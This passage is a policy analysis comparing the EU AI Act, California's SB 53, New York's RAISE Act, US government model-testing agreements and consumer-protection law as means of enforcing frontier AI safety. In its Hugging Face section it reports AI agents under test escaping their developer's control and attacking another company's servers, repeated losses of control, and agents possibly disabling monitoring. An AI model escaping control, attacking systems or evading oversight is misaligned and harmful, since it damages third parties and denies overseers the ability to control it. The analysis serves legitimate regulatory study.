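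A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Microsoft's promise to publish changes to its own framework within 30 days matches the last of these duties. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The text from the California Legislature also requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

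SB 53 turns a company's own safety framework into a legal duty, so a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation as well as embarrassment. The law does not set the level of safety a framework has to achieve, and it punishes broken commitments more readily than weak ones, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher penalty for repeated violations. It is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services,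 where large developers will have to file a statement that includes information about their owners. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Size of developer | No minimum | Strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
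| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a framework, report on models and incidents | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Power to inspect | Documents and the model itself | No special power; the attorney general can issue subpoenas | New office receives filings; no clear power to test models |
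| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer that rented 10,000 chips for 100 days, as in the example of how a host estimates training compute, could train a model with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU threshold but below the threshold in California and New York, which is ten times higher. If the developer sold the model in Europe, EU law would require it to run tests, report incidents and take security measures, but the California and New York laws would impose no obligations on it.

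The penalties differ even more. California's maximum is $1 million, which Alphabet took in as revenue in a little over a minute, on average, in the quarter to June 2026. A developer could violate the law many times and still pay less in fines than it would lose by delaying a release. In California, the publicity and lawsuits that might follow a finding are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

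### How far the laws reach cloud companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each earn far more than $500 million a year, so California's strictest duties apply to any of them that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders often can't tell which models qualify, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Google's largest Gemini models are very likely above the European threshold. Oracle mainly hosts other companies' models, and a company that only hosts models has no developer duties under any of the three laws.

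Under the AI Act, a developer remains responsible for its model when a cloud company resells it, as Anthropic does when a European business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon could take on duties if it modified the model heavily. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records about them and be able to shut down their work. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 dropped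 the duties on cluster operators, and a California Assembly committee described it as a "very light-touch approach" that was much narrower than its predecessor.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents at the developer. An engineer at a cloud company who noticed something alarming about a tenant's training run would have to rely on California's general employment law.

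### Testing agreements with the US government

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements that let it test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities. Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure a model's full abilities. The centre said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them.

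These agreements are stronger than an ordinary pledge because the tester works for the government and isn't paid by the company. That avoids the conflict of interest in the Gujarat pollution audits and, potentially, in the White House accord. Government testers may also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private auditor does not.

No statute obliges a company to submit a model, and the centre can't stop a release because of what it finds. The agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much notice a company must give or whether it can withhold a model. If Microsoft released a model that had done badly in the tests, the centre could warn other parts of the government but could not fine Microsoft. A company that wants government contracts or fears being blamed later may still act on the centre's findings.

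Congress could fairly easily turn these agreements into binding oversight by requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing and specifying what happens after a bad result. The testing methods and some of the working relationships already exist, so the agreements are a better starting point for a law than most pledges.

### When a false promise breaks the law

Regulators can use consumer-protection law to punish a false safety claim even where no AI law applies. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, as it has done with websites' privacy policies. State attorneys general enforce similar laws.

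The claim has to be specific, though. A promise about the future is harder to judge than a statement like "We tested this model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it," which describes something that either happened or did not. A company is most exposed if it keeps advertising a safeguard it has stopped using.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that forbids further deception, and violating the order can bring a large penalty. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That seven-year gap was nearly as long as the delay in the EU's Android case.

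In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible consumer-protection violations. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry shows that the FTC believes its existing powers extend to safety claims by AI developers, but so far it has not established that either company deceived anyone, and the FTC has not announced a case against them. It also does not settle whether a cloud company's announcement about "safe" AI infrastructure is a claim that customers rely on.

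State laws can impose penalties from the first violation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harms the state attributes to ChatGPT, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot by November. These cases mostly concern children, medical advice and violence rather than the training of frontier models.

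### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is the best available case for comparing pledges with law, because OpenAI was subject to both. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

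OpenAI's earlier pledges covered little of this situation. The 2023 White House commitments required it to guard its models' weights, but nobody stole a model here, and the agents broke out during the kind of testing that the commitments encouraged. The Seoul commitments let OpenAI decide which risks were severe enough to stop for. Its own assurances were more relevant, since the complaint alleges that it told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. None of these promises gave Hugging Face or the public a right to be notified within a fixed time.

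California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not help much either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays Politico's report that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The reason is SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose agents spent two days inside another firm's servers could therefore conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

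The European rules came closer. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that this covered its experimental models. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI announced the attack. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

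OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July although none of these rules required it to. That deserves some credit, but Hugging Face already knew. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. As Constantin notes, though, the proposed definition is narrow, and it might not cover agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's data.

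State officials used powers they already had. Attorneys general from several states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued subpoenas and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, less than four months after the announcement.

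Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties and make it give up any profits from the conduct. Californian authorities have used nuisance law before against products that they said companies knew to be dangerous. In 2019, paint manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million over lead paint in homes. But judges have often been reluctant to extend nuisance law to new industries, so the nuisance claim against OpenAI could fail.

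The complaint's caption refers to these two bodies of law and not to SB 53. Unfair competition law also allows claims over business practices that violate other statutes, so a case like this can still rely on SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 is supposed to punish that kind of failure when the policy is part of the framework.

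The investigation has already produced information that the pledges did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also says the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered the subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of messages. A subpoena is stronger than a request under a memorandum of understanding, but a company with good lawyers can delay its answer. The next step is to ask a judge to compel one, which no one can do under the White House accord.

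Everything in the complaint is an allegation, and OpenAI disputes the case. Pusateri said the case seemed to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a fair argument for industry-wide rules, particularly since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. It is a weaker defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own safeguards.

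The lawsuit's caption lists OpenAI's foundation, its business and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no cloud company. Whichever hosts supplied the computers, neither their safety pledges nor the three frontier AI laws required them to notice the attack.

### Enforcement so far

Neither the European Commission nor California appears to have announced a penalty against a frontier developer under the frontier AI laws so far. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short for a serious investigation, but California has had that power for most of a year.

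The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said the framework's original wording was ambiguous.

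A court might agree with either side. Under the law, a state official can now decide whether to take the dispute to court, whereas Google's critics in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case could only write a letter. But Fortune (2026) reported that the state would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no result has become public in the ten months since, so a watchdog whose complaint goes unanswered is in much the same position as before the law.

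Part of the difficulty is that regulators have limited capacity. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of the most capable models. Regulators also compete with companies that pay specialists far more. An office with few experts has to rely on developers' own tests, which is also part of the problem with pledges.

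Exemptions also limit these rules. The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could exclude much of what Amazon plans to run for American agencies, even if Amazon ran it in Europe. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

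California began to fill some of these gaps in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register by January 2029, after which only auditors on it may carry out the audits these laws cover. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Connecticut and Virginia already have similar laws. These rules could make an auditor more trustworthy, including one that a company hires under the White House accord, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

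OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members have included Microsoft and Oracle, opposed them. According to Xinhua, it argued that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. That is a reasonable worry for a company that may need a different audit in each state, though the argument would be stronger if a national standard were close.

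Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the rules would revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to the recent cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Planned standards do not bind developers until the state adopts them, but the sequence suggests that a legislature or governor can respond to an incident within months when a basic law already exists.

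### Federal attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding under the order.

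Newsom replied the same day that sole federal control "in practice would mean no AI safeguards" (Governor of California, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs Congress to pass a law or a court to find that the state has exceeded its powers. SB 53 therefore took effect on schedule three weeks later.

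Companies have good reason to want a single national rule. A developer releases the same model in every state, and 50 different incident forms would take up safety staff's time without making anyone safer. New York reduced this problem by copying most of California's text. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

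Whether overriding state law is a good idea depends mainly on what would replace it. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, which could be stricter than California's and would also cover developers based elsewhere. A federal law that only cancelled the state rules would leave American developers with the accord, the testing agreements and the general law on deception and damage. Companies that sell in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act, so the EU would become their main source of binding rules on frontier models.

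### The rules under the five questions

The table includes consumer-protection law alongside the frontier AI laws because it has so far led to the most consequential action over a frontier safety failure.

| Arrangement | Precise enough to break? | Independent check? | Consequence of a breach? | Reaches the developers and activities that carry the risk? | Can the company withdraw alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
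| EU AI Act | In part; the code adds detail | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP; some doubt about testing before release; hosts only through contracts | No, unless it leaves the European market |
| EU code of practice | Mostly, including incident deadlines | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Harder to show compliance with the Act | Signatories' own models; no duty on hosts to supervise tenants | Yes, but the Act still applies |
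| California's SB 53 | Deadlines yes; safety standards depend on the company's framework | Attorney general can investigate; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation | Large developers; it missed the Hugging Face attack; not hosts | No, but it can rewrite its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers; not hosts | No, but it can rewrite its framework |
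| US government testing agreements | Unknown; the terms are not public | Yes, by government staff | None in law | Signatories' own models, before and after release | Probably |
| Consumer-protection law | Only if the company's claim was specific | FTC, state attorneys general and courts | Court orders, and penalties under many state laws | Any company that makes a misleading claim, including a host | It can stop making the claim, but stays liable for past ones |
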